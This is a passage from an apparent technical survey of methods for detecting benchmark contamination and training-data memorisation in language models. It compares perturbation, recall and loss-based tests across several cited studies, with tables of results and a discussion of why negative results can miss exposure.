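Outsiders rarely have a clean version of the tested model. Opoku and Banahene instead give the same model new questions that nobody has published, edited in the same way. They write the drop on the public benchmark as

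$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

where τ is the part due to earlier exposure and b is the drop that the edit would cause anyway. The new questions provide an estimate of b. Because they may differ from the benchmark, the tester also states how large an error in that estimate, ρ, the conclusion can tolerate.

The same control also accounts for the effects of odd tokenisation. A typing error can split a common word such as "power" into rare fragments, which may impair a model's performance on any text. If typing errors lower performance on unseen items as much as on the tested ones, memorisation is not needed to explain the drop. Replacing the word with an ordinary synonym is a useful further check because it changes the wording without creating rare fragments.

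Some models are sensitive to the form of the prompt. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model that had memorised too much of its fine-tuning data scored 76.4% on GSM8K with the usual prompt, and between 70.3% and 74.7% with four different harmless opening sentences. The model had memorised the same amount in every case, so the spread between the openings must have another cause. Navarro Carranza likewise attributes some errors on reworded questions to rigid rules about the format of the answer. Testers can measure this sensitivity by changing only the instructions, on both old and unseen items.

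Weak skill can also look like memorisation. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts may succeed on the original and fail on the edited version by luck, or because it knows the method only in its usual form. The right comparison is with unseen items that the model solves about as often as the old ones before any edit. Testing each version several times reduces the role of luck.

### Other causes of stability

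After a perturbation, a model's output may stay the same because the item is easy or the model is very capable. Testing the model on unseen items of matched difficulty shows how much of the stability these factors explain. Editing the item so that its correct answer changes separates skill from recitation more directly.

The edit may also be too small to disturb recall. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that renaming variables may not have been enough for some memorised programs. Trying several edit sizes guards against this. The edit can also miss the part the model remembers. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Opoku and Banahene reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged, so a model that remembered the text of the correct option could still choose it.

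### The same drop with different causes

Consider two models that both score 80% on 1,000 old benchmark questions and 68% after heavy rewording. The tester also writes 1,000 new questions in the same style and rewords them in the same way. These invented figures are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Old questions: original | Reworded | New questions: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
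| A | 80 | 68 | 62 | 61 |
| B | 80 | 68 | 79 | 68 |

When the questions are reworded, Model A loses 12 points on the old ones but only one on the new ones, so the ordinary effect of rewording leaves 11 points unexplained. Model B loses 12 points on the old questions and 11 on the new ones, which leaves one point unexplained. If the new questions give an estimate of the ordinary effect that is off by up to 3 points, the unexplained drop is between 8 and 14 points for Model A and between −2 and 4 for Model B, ignoring sampling error. Memorisation is a good explanation for Model A's drop, while Model B seems to do worse on reworded questions whether or not it has seen the originals.

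Even after the rewording, Model A scores 7 points higher on the old questions than on the new ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, this gap is probably due to memorisation that survived the rewording, as it did in Opoku and Banahene's experiment. Memorisation would then have inflated the original score by 18 points, and the 11-point drop would understate its effect.

The tester also tries lighter edits on the old questions. Model A scores 79% after light rewording and 78% after moderate rewording, then falls to 68% after the heavier edits. Model B declines steadily, scoring 76% after light rewording and 72% after moderate rewording. If the tester had stopped at moderate rewording and had not used the new questions, they would have seen a drop of 2 points for Model A and 8 for Model B, and would have suspected the wrong model.

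## How accurate are the tests when the training data is known?

To find out how often a test is right, researchers need items that were in a model's training data and comparable items that were not. Some use models whose training data is public. Others insert items into the training data, or sort texts by whether they were published before or after the training cutoff. A test can look accurate on texts sorted by date but do little better than chance when the texts included in the training data were chosen at random.

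### Where known members and non-members come from

The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, has a training split and a test split drawn from the same sources, so a researcher can sample passages from both and know which ones Pythia saw. However, passages from the training split (members) and the test split (non-members) often share material, which weakens this design. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) demonstrates this by counting the short word sequences they have in common, and argues that the overlap and the size of the data blur the distinction between members and non-members. If a test flags a non-member that has a near-copy in the training data, the researcher counts a false alarm, even though the model may have memorised the text.

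Inserting items deliberately avoids much of this. Wei and colleagues inserted items at random into the training data of their Hubble models. They first removed 7,540 training documents that matched one of the items, so that the actual number of copies would be close to the planned number.

Adding items to a finished model by further training takes much less compute, but it also changes the model in other ways. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to correct for this. They continued training a small Pythia model on text that included four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and held back 200 others. They repeated this with five random seeds, each time also training a control model on the same text without the questions. Any gap between the two groups of questions in the control model could not come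 from exposure, so they subtracted it. Exact copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with shuffled words. Comparison with the control models showed that the apparent signal from training on the answers alone was drift in the baseline.

### Why dates mislead

Sorting texts by date is popular because it needs no access to the training data. WikiMIA, for instance, treats Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as members of the training data and later ones as non-members. But anyone could sort many of these articles without consulting the model. For example, an article that describes an election in 2024 cannot have been in training data that ends in 2023.

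Researchers can measure this problem with a classifier that sees only the texts. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied a classifier based only on word counts to six collections, ranging from books to papers, that other researchers had assembled after a model's release. They found strong differences between the supposed members and non-members in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) also reports that simple methods with no knowledge of the model reliably separate the two groups, and concludes that existing evaluations cannot be trusted.

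If a test reaches an AUROC of 80% on a collection where a word counter also reaches 80%, it may be detecting memory, but it may also be responding to new names and topics, which raise a model's loss on any recent text. Fu and colleagues showed how strong this kind of effect can be without using dates. They took members from one part of the Pile and non-members from another, and ranked them by perplexity. This mostly sorted the texts by subject, so the AUROC was high when the members came from a part that Pythia finds easy to predict and the non-members from a hard one, and low when the difficulty was reversed.

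Differences in topic between the training texts and the controls affect recall tests less if they require a long exact match, because a difference in topic does not enable a model to write fifty unpredictable tokens. The controls still need endings that are as easy to guess as those of the training texts.

Shihab and colleagues therefore trust a set of known items only if a text-only classifier cannot tell members from non-members. Six of their own sets failed this check because the members and non-members came from different collections. For a later experiment, they randomly split a single collection in half and continued training the models on one half. A date-based set could in principle pass the check, for example if the texts have kept the same fixed format over time.

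### Ordinary pretraining data

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and sorted the methods' assumptions into eight kinds. They tested three of these on up to 1,000 texts from the training split and 1,000 from the test split of each dataset. The first is that models give higher probabilities to texts they were trained on. To test recall, they fed the model the true text and counted how often the next token was among its five (or more) most likely choices, rather than asking it to generate text. To test CDD's assumption that outputs vary less for training texts, they measured the entropy of the model's most likely next tokens instead of drawing samples.

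These are AUROCs, in per cent, for one dataset per model. Where Fu and colleagues tested several datasets, it is the one on which the scores did best on average:

| Score | Pythia 6.9B, ArXiv papers | OLMo 2 7B, Isabelle proofs | Zephyr 7B, chats | BioMistral 7B, medical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the first 200 tokens | 50.9 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 99.4 |
| Next token among the top five | 52.7 | 48.7 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
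| Entropy of the top five tokens | 52.0 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 93.2 |

Pythia and OLMo 2 were trained on these texts during pretraining, and every score in their columns is close to chance. Zephyr and BioMistral were trained on theirs during fine-tuning, and their scores vary widely.

The choice of score can matter a lot, as BioMistral's column shows. Perplexity separates members from non-members almost perfectly (99.4%), yet the recall score does worse than chance. The average perplexity was 1.4 for members and 3.0 for non-members, so the true token was probably among the top five nearly everywhere in both groups, leaving little difference for the recall score to measure. The perplexity result still needs a check with a text-only classifier, because the two splits of a medical dataset may differ in content.

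The study ran no perturbation tests. For neighbourhood comparison, Fu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Maini and colleagues on splits of the Pile. Replacing words with synonyms, changing white space, characters or capital letters, and deleting text at random all failed to separate members from non-members. Fu and colleagues say it is still unverified that a model's accuracy falls when a tester alters memorised questions, because checking it requires a suitable altered version of every item.

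Some tests may still be able to detect a leaked benchmark, because a popular test question may have been copied to many websites, whereas a random passage from a pretraining collection may have occurred only once or twice.

### How repetition changes detection

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of repetition directly. These are the AUROCs, in per cent, for their Hubble model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are items of the same type that the random assignment left out:

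| Items and score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-known books, loss | 53.9 | 55.6 | 73.2 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Invented biographies, loss | 53.8 | 65.2 | 89.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MMLU questions, loss | 52.9 | 62.8 | 85.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MMLU questions, Min-K%++ | 58.0 | 73.1 | 94.3 | 99.4 | 98.6 |

Min-K%++ refines Min-K%, a score that averages over only the least likely tokens in a text. It was usually the best of the four scores that Wei and colleagues compared, but it barely beat chance at detecting items that occurred once in the training data. Plain loss was enough to detect items that occurred 64 times.

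The copy numbers do not carry over to other models. With 100 billion training tokens instead of 500 billion, the same number of copies led to stronger memorisation, so a commercial model trained on many trillions of tokens might need more copies. But the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorised items from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one.

All four scores use token probabilities, so the table covers neither recall nor perturbation tests. Wei and colleagues measured recall separately, on Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The difference in loss was significant at four copies, but the difference in word-for-word continuation was not significant until 16, so between those counts a recall test can miss an effect that a loss test finds. A comparable experiment with rewordings or neighbours on the Hubble models would show how many copies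 perturbation tests need to detect a difference.

An AUROC near 50% for single items can still be useful for a whole benchmark, because weak evidence adds up. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of items a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting contamination at a 5% false-positive rate:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{q\,e}\right)^2$$

Here q is the contaminated share of the benchmark, and e is the gap between the average scores of members and non-members, divided by the standard deviation among non-members. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the 58.0% for MMLU questions with one copy corresponds to an e of about 0.29. A tester with plenty of matched controls would then need about 76 items to detect a leak of the whole benchmark, and about 7,600 to detect a leak of one tenth of it. With 16 copies, where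 the figure is 94.3%, detecting a leak of one tenth would take about 120 items.

These are rough guides. Shihab and colleagues tried the formula on nine combinations of model and data with valid controls, and it gave the wrong sample size for all nine. They had more success when they simulated the whole test beforehand.

### Five detectors on one contaminated model

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compared five methods on eight datasets, using GPT-4, Claude 3 and two Llama models. The recall test was Golchin and Surdeanu's guided completion. The method closest to a perturbation test was a quiz like Golchin and Surdeanu's, in which the model has to pick the original from among copies with replaced words. The other three were a test of whether the model prefers a dataset's published order to a shuffled one, a quiz about which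 item comes next, and Min-K%.

For a check with known answers, they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on chosen shares of six benchmarks, in three passes. They kept the questions but replaced the answers with worked solutions, as developers often do. These are the percentages of originals that the model picked in the word-replacement quiz, where guessing gives 25%:

| Benchmark split | Share used in fine-tuning | Before | After |
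|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, test | 100 | 29 | 33 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100 | 33 | 38 |
| ARC, training | 50 | 27 | 29 |
| ARC, test | 0 | 25 | 31 |
| DROP, training | 50 | 29 | 29 |
| DROP, test | 0 | 38 | 33 |
| HumanEval | 25 | 75 | 76 |
| GSM8K, training | 25 | 60 | 37 |
| GSM8K, test | 0 | 62 | 57 |

The results had no clear relation to the share of each split that the model had trained on. The largest change was a 23-point fall on a split the model had partly trained on, and one of the larger rises was on a split it had not trained on. Guided completion did no better. After fine-tuning, it found no exact or near-exact match in any split, even for the two benchmarks the model had trained on in full. Before fine-tuning, it had found four near-exact matches for HumanEval and one for GSM8K.

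Three passes over a question is light exposure by the standards of the Hubble experiment, so there may have been little memorisation to detect. The completion test also used only ten items per split. The study is better evidence that these methods cannot estimate how much of a benchmark a developer trained on.

All the Min-K% values fell after fine-tuning, which also surprised Samuel and colleagues. The published values are positive, which an average log probability cannot be, so their sign must have been reversed. Lower values then mean that the model found the text more predictable, as we would expect after fine-tuning. The values fell almost as much on splits that the model had not trained on. On GSM8K, they fell by 1.75 for the training split and 1.65 for the unused test split. Most of the change therefore reflects familiarity with the type of question.

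Across all models and datasets, the completion test's p-values had a correlation of −0.07 with quiz accuracy. If the two methods agreed, the correlation would be strongly negative, because low p-values would go with high accuracy. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each p-value was based on ten items, but a tester who used one method could easily have reached a different verdict with the other.

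### Verdicts on whole datasets

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested whether methods could tell which dataset splits a model had trained on, using 25 models with known training data. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. None of them was a recall test.

One of the three methods, CoDeC, is a perturbation test in the broad sense. It places another item from the same dataset before the tested item and checks whether the model becomes less confident about the tested item. The added item usually helps on unfamiliar data because it shows the format, but it adds little on data the model has already learned and may disrupt recall. CoDeC classifies a dataset as contaminated if confidence falls for more than 80% of items.

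The other two methods combine several loss-based scores. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspected split with a similar one that the model has not seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another language model write the comparison texts. Adding up the published results gives these numbers of correct verdicts, with inconclusive ones counted as wrong:

| Method | Pythia, parts of the Pile | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total |
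|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

CoDeC flagged all 32 splits of the Pile, seen and unseen alike, so its 16 correct verdicts don't show that it can tell them apart. It seems to measure whether a model is familiar with this kind of text. However, Zarzecki and colleagues found that its scores were higher on average for pretraining data than for benchmarks the model had never trained on, so it may be useful for comparing many models on one dataset.

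In the OLMo 2 column, a method that always answered "not trained on" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, because OLMo 2 trained on the training split of GSM8K but not on its test split or on either split of MMLU or DROP. LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged GSM8K's training split for all three model sizes, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP every time, so its success on GSM8K is weak evidence that it detected training. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's two splits may differ in difficulty or style, a flaw that also undermines comparisons by date.

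Machine-written comparison texts introduce a similar flaw. When the model generating them was trained on only 2,000 texts per split, a text-only classifier could distinguish its output from the originals with an AUROC of 79% to 90%. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a model trained on nearly all the available data, the AUROC fell to between 51% and 57%, and the number of correct verdicts on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 of 32. Few benchmarks have enough text to train such a model.

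### Conflicting evidence on Defects4J

A recall test and a perturbation test seem to contradict each other on Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects that was first released in 2014. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) found that The Stack, a large public collection of code, contains 80% of the projects the faults came from. They gave nine open models parts of the corrected files and checked whether each model predicted the next five tokens exactly. They used files from projects created in 2024 as controls.

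CodeGen-Multi, the oldest model, was right 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 percentage points more than on the new projects. In one file it reproduced a dozen lines exactly, including the programmers' comments. The difference was 14 points for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 performed about equally well on all the benchmarks, and Ramos and colleagues saw only limited signs of memorisation in it.

Djiré and colleagues found the opposite in their perturbation study of code models, which measured sensitivity as the largest fall in performance as the input changes. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their corrections, it was below 0.1 in every model, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 on most other security benchmarks. They suggest that the models may have learned to handle these problems in general.

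The choice of models explains part of the conflict. The strongest evidence of recall comes from CodeGen-Multi, which Djiré and colleagues did not test. But Ramos and colleagues found the lowest loss on Defects4J in every model they examined, including smaller members of the StarCoder and Code Llama families that Djiré and colleagues used. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the date and style of the new files may explain some of the difference in loss. Five tokens of code are also easy to guess, since the models averaged 47% to 48% accuracy even on the new projects.

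A larger part of the conflict probably comes from what the two studies measured. Ramos and colleagues tested whether a model had memorised the text of a file, most of which is unrelated to the fault. Djiré and colleagues gave models the faulty program with its variables renamed and measured how well they repaired it. A model that has memorised a much-copied file can still fail to use that memory in a repair, or it can recognise the program despite the new names. In either case, sensitivity would be low even though the file was in the training data and the model could recite it.

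A model that rarely repairs the faults in Defects4J can also have a low sensitivity score, because its performance has little room to fall. In a task such as spotting security flaws, a model that calls nearly every program vulnerable would have a sensitivity close to zero, regardless of what it had memorised. This could explain the CVEFixes figures. The completion study did not include that benchmark, so it offers no conflicting evidence there.

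The model may have generalised, but low sensitivity alone is poor evidence that it did. A model that had learned to repair such faults should do about as well on new ones of the same difficulty. StarCoder 2 would suit an experiment because it trained on The Stack, and researchers can look up which corrected files were there. They could run the completion and renaming tests on those files and on recent faults that the model repairs equally often. If it completed only the old files but renaming hardly affected its repairs of either group, it would have memorised the text without depending on it for its repairs.

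## What can a negative result miss?

When a test detects few members, its failure to flag an item is weak evidence that the item is not a member. At a false-positive rate of 1%, neighbourhood comparison detected only 8.29% of the news summaries that Mattern and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. If a summary has a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a failure to flag it lowers that chance to 48%.

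Some causes of missed items affect only recall tests. Others would defeat a perturbation test too.

### Text that a model has memorised but almost never produces

A recall test that samples from the model can find the rest of a training passage only if a sample contains it. As with probabilistic extraction, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, where p is the probability of success in a single attempt. When p is small, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, or 299 when p is 1%.

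Cooper and colleagues measured how much memorised text a model would be unlikely to produce in any realistic number of attempts. They took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book that the same author published after that data ends. For example, they paired *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They moved a window through every book and calculated the probability that the model would continue each 50-token prefix with exactly the next 50 tokens. The highest probability in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten, became the threshold for memorisation in the earlier one. Before setting the threshold, they removed passages in which the later book quotes older texts, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

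These are the shares of each book covered by passages above its threshold, and above a threshold 100,000 times higher:

| Book | Threshold | Share above it | Share above the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

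A threshold of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage corresponds to an average probability of about 38% per token. No passage of the later novel's own prose exceeded this threshold. Even so, a 95% chance of generating a passage at the threshold would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. About another 56% counts as memorised, but that much sampling would not be expected to recover it. The exact share is uncertain because the threshold comes from a single book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate. But most of the result holds at the much higher threshold, so a slight mismatch between the two novels can't explain it.

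*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, yet only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. A tester would probably be right to conclude that the model had not memorised the book, but wrong to conclude that the book was not in the training data.

Perturbation tests that score generated text, such as PEARL, would have the same difficulty as sampling, because the model's performance can fall only if it continues the intact prompt well. Neighbourhood comparison uses the loss instead of generated text, so it could in principle detect these passages. But it has done poorly on pretraining data, and anyone who can run it can also calculate the probability of the rest of the passage directly, as Cooper and colleagues did.

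### Exposure without recall

Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The two distilled models in Anand's audit are derived from Qwen2.5-Math models. When shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the larger Qwen2.5-Math model completes more than half of the problems exactly, while the distilled model derived from it completes 2.6%. For both distilled models, most flags disappeared in the comparison with other model families.

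The distilled models may have stopped reciting the problems but still benefit from having seen them, or distillation may have erased both the recitation and the benefit. Anand calls the result "consistent with, not proof of" a missed case of contamination, because earlier studies of how later training affects contamination did not cover distillation.

Editing the problems so that their answers change would directly test whether a model benefits from having seen the originals, even if it can't recite them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on up to 316 copies of the MATH test set. The most contaminated models solved nearly all the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, no model solved more than 0.04%, so the edits exposed the contamination.

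Those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost nothing without memory. A distilled reasoning model can work out the answers to many competition problems, so its accuracy would fall much less. The tester would again need new problems of equal difficulty as a control.

Anand also checked whether Olmo 3 is flagged more often on problems it saw in training. No search index covers Olmo 3's training data, so Anand searched two substitutes: the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, and DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text. With 60% of each problem shown, the ROUGE-L rule flagged one of the 28 problems whose middle passage occurs in DCLM-baseline, and 16 of the 163 whose middle passage occurs in neither collection.

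If exposure made no difference, one or none of the 28 problems would be flagged by chance more than a fifth of the time. So the result doesn't show that exposed problems are flagged less often, and it gives no sign that they are flagged more often. Anand concludes that predictable endings explain Olmo 3's flags better than recall does. The comparison cannot give a miss rate, because the developers removed matches with MATH from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, and some of the 28 problems may never have been in its training data.

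The Hubble models remain the firmer evidence that exposure can lower a passage's loss before it produces word-for-word recall.

### Exposure in other words

A model could learn the answer to the problem about $2^{24}$ from a web page that words the problem differently, without ever seeing the wording in MATH-500. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) lists forums, blog posts and teaching material as common places for benchmark questions to leak. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions and text written by other models. A completion test checks whether the model can reproduce the original wording, so it may miss this kind of contamination.

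In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that could teach a model to solve a test item. A program retrieved the training texts closest in meaning to each item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming site Codeforces. The best single filter that developers use to remove test items from training data caught only 6.5% of these duplicates.

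The figure for MBPP overstates the cause for concern. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and the matching training text is a different function that does the same thing. Any large collection of Python code will contain many such functions, and a programming model is supposed to learn to write them.

The training experiments are more worrying for testers. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half of the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. When reworked puzzles made up only about four in every 10,000 training examples, a rate the team considers realistic, accuracy on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Some of the gain may come from the worked reasoning Claude Opus 4.5 supplied for the training puzzles, since reasoning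 from a better model produced larger gains.

Comparing MuSR with new puzzles in the same style would show no gap here, because accuracy rises on both. That negative result would be correct about memorisation, since the model does equally well on puzzles it has not seen in any form. But the MuSR score might overstate how well the model reasons elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues found no gain on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so it is a poor test of transfer.

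Translation can also hide exposure, as Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found. They fine-tuned four models on English training questions, with or without Arabic translations of the MMLU test questions, then tested them in English. They also asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often a model gave the same answer all three times. These are the results in per cent:

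| Model | English accuracy: no translations | All translations | Same answer in three languages: no translations | All translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 69.0 | 23.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 43.1 | 17.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 | 9.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 85.1 |

Accuracy rose in every model after the translated test questions were added to training, but recall tests found little sign of memorisation. When Abbas and colleagues hid a wrong answer option and asked the models for its text, the average ROUGE-L score never exceeded 0.13. The loss-based score Min-K%++ did worse than chance. Adding the translations also increased the amount of training, so exposure to the test questions may not explain the whole gain.

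Shuffling the answer options revealed almost nothing, because the models chose the originally correct letter only about as often as chance would predict. Agreement between languages rose with exposure, but it is hard to interpret. Gemma's answers agreed across languages on 85% of the questions, but only 28% of its English answers were correct, so most of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. A tendency to choose the same letter could produce this. Mistral gained the most accuracy from the translations, yet its agreement rose the least.

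Rewording the question is also a poor way to detect exposure to a paraphrase, because a model may do better on the reworded version, as in Xiao and Cheng's experiment. Edits that change the correct answer are more promising, because the edit has to affect what the model learned, and a paraphrase usually has the same answer as the original. Park and colleagues' altered pictures detected models that had trained on reworded questions.

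### Training after the exposure

The forgetting that Bordt and colleagues saw in a small model also happens in a larger one. They inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After they continued training on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. The model no longer differed significantly from an uncontaminated one on two of the benchmarks, but kept an advantage of about 2 points on the other two.

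Training on new text seems to contribute to this forgetting. When the researchers instead trained a smaller model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the difference in loss between leaked and unseen questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

A perturbation test based on accuracy cannot detect contamination that no longer affects accuracy. This is a miss only if the tester wants to know what was in the training data, because the negative result is correct if the question is whether the score is inflated.

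A correct negative result may not stay correct after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over the clean ones. They then trained both versions further without test questions, and the contaminated models gained an advantage of 2 to 4 points in nearly every comparison they report.

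The individual gaps are barely distinguishable from noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so by the researchers' formula the 95% margin of error for a gap is nearly 4 points when accuracy is around 50%. This margin doesn't include random variation between training runs. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than their size, although the comparisons are not independent because each contaminated model appears in more than one.

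Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage on GSM8K but almost none on GSMPlus. After reinforcement learning, they had an advantage on both, though a smaller one on GSMPlus. Comparing original and edited problems could reveal the contamination in the fine-tuned models, but it would understate the effect in those trained with reinforcement learning. Before the further training, the comparison would have shown almost nothing in any of the models.

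Fine-tuning does not always restore memorised content. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the MATH training problems, test loss fell in models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but rose in those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were losing the memorised solutions faster than learning to solve such problems.

Recall can also fade and return. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) describes models that stopped reproducing email addresses from their training data, then produced some of them again after training on text that shared short sequences with those addresses. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), on the same kind of privacy risk, cautions that failing to recover information directly does not show that the model has lost it or that the model still stores it intact.

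Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can weaken the signals used by many kinds of detector, including perturbation tests.

### Refusals and output filters

A chat service may withhold text that its model could produce. Developers can train a model to decline requests for copyrighted passages, and a separate program can compare the output with protected texts and block a match before the user sees it. A tester who counts a refusal as a failed completion records a negative result, even though the refusal does not show whether the model memorised the passage.

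A tester can see when a model refuses, but a filter may replace or cut off a passage without explanation, so an outsider can't tell how much it has hidden. Running published weights directly avoids a filter outside the model, but it does not undo training that taught the model to refuse.

Filters that block long copied passages should interfere less with tests that need only short answers. Such a filter should not block the reply "7", so a tester can edit a question and still count how often the model gives the old answer. Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz has the same advantage. Its estimates for GPT-4 were far higher than the completion rates, but filters may not be the reason.

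Perturbation tests that need long outputs lack this advantage. If a filter blocks the continuation of the intact prompt, PEARL's score starts low and has little room to fall, so PEARL misses the item. CDD can make the opposite error. If a service gives the same refusal 50 times, CDD flags the item as memorised because the outputs are identical.
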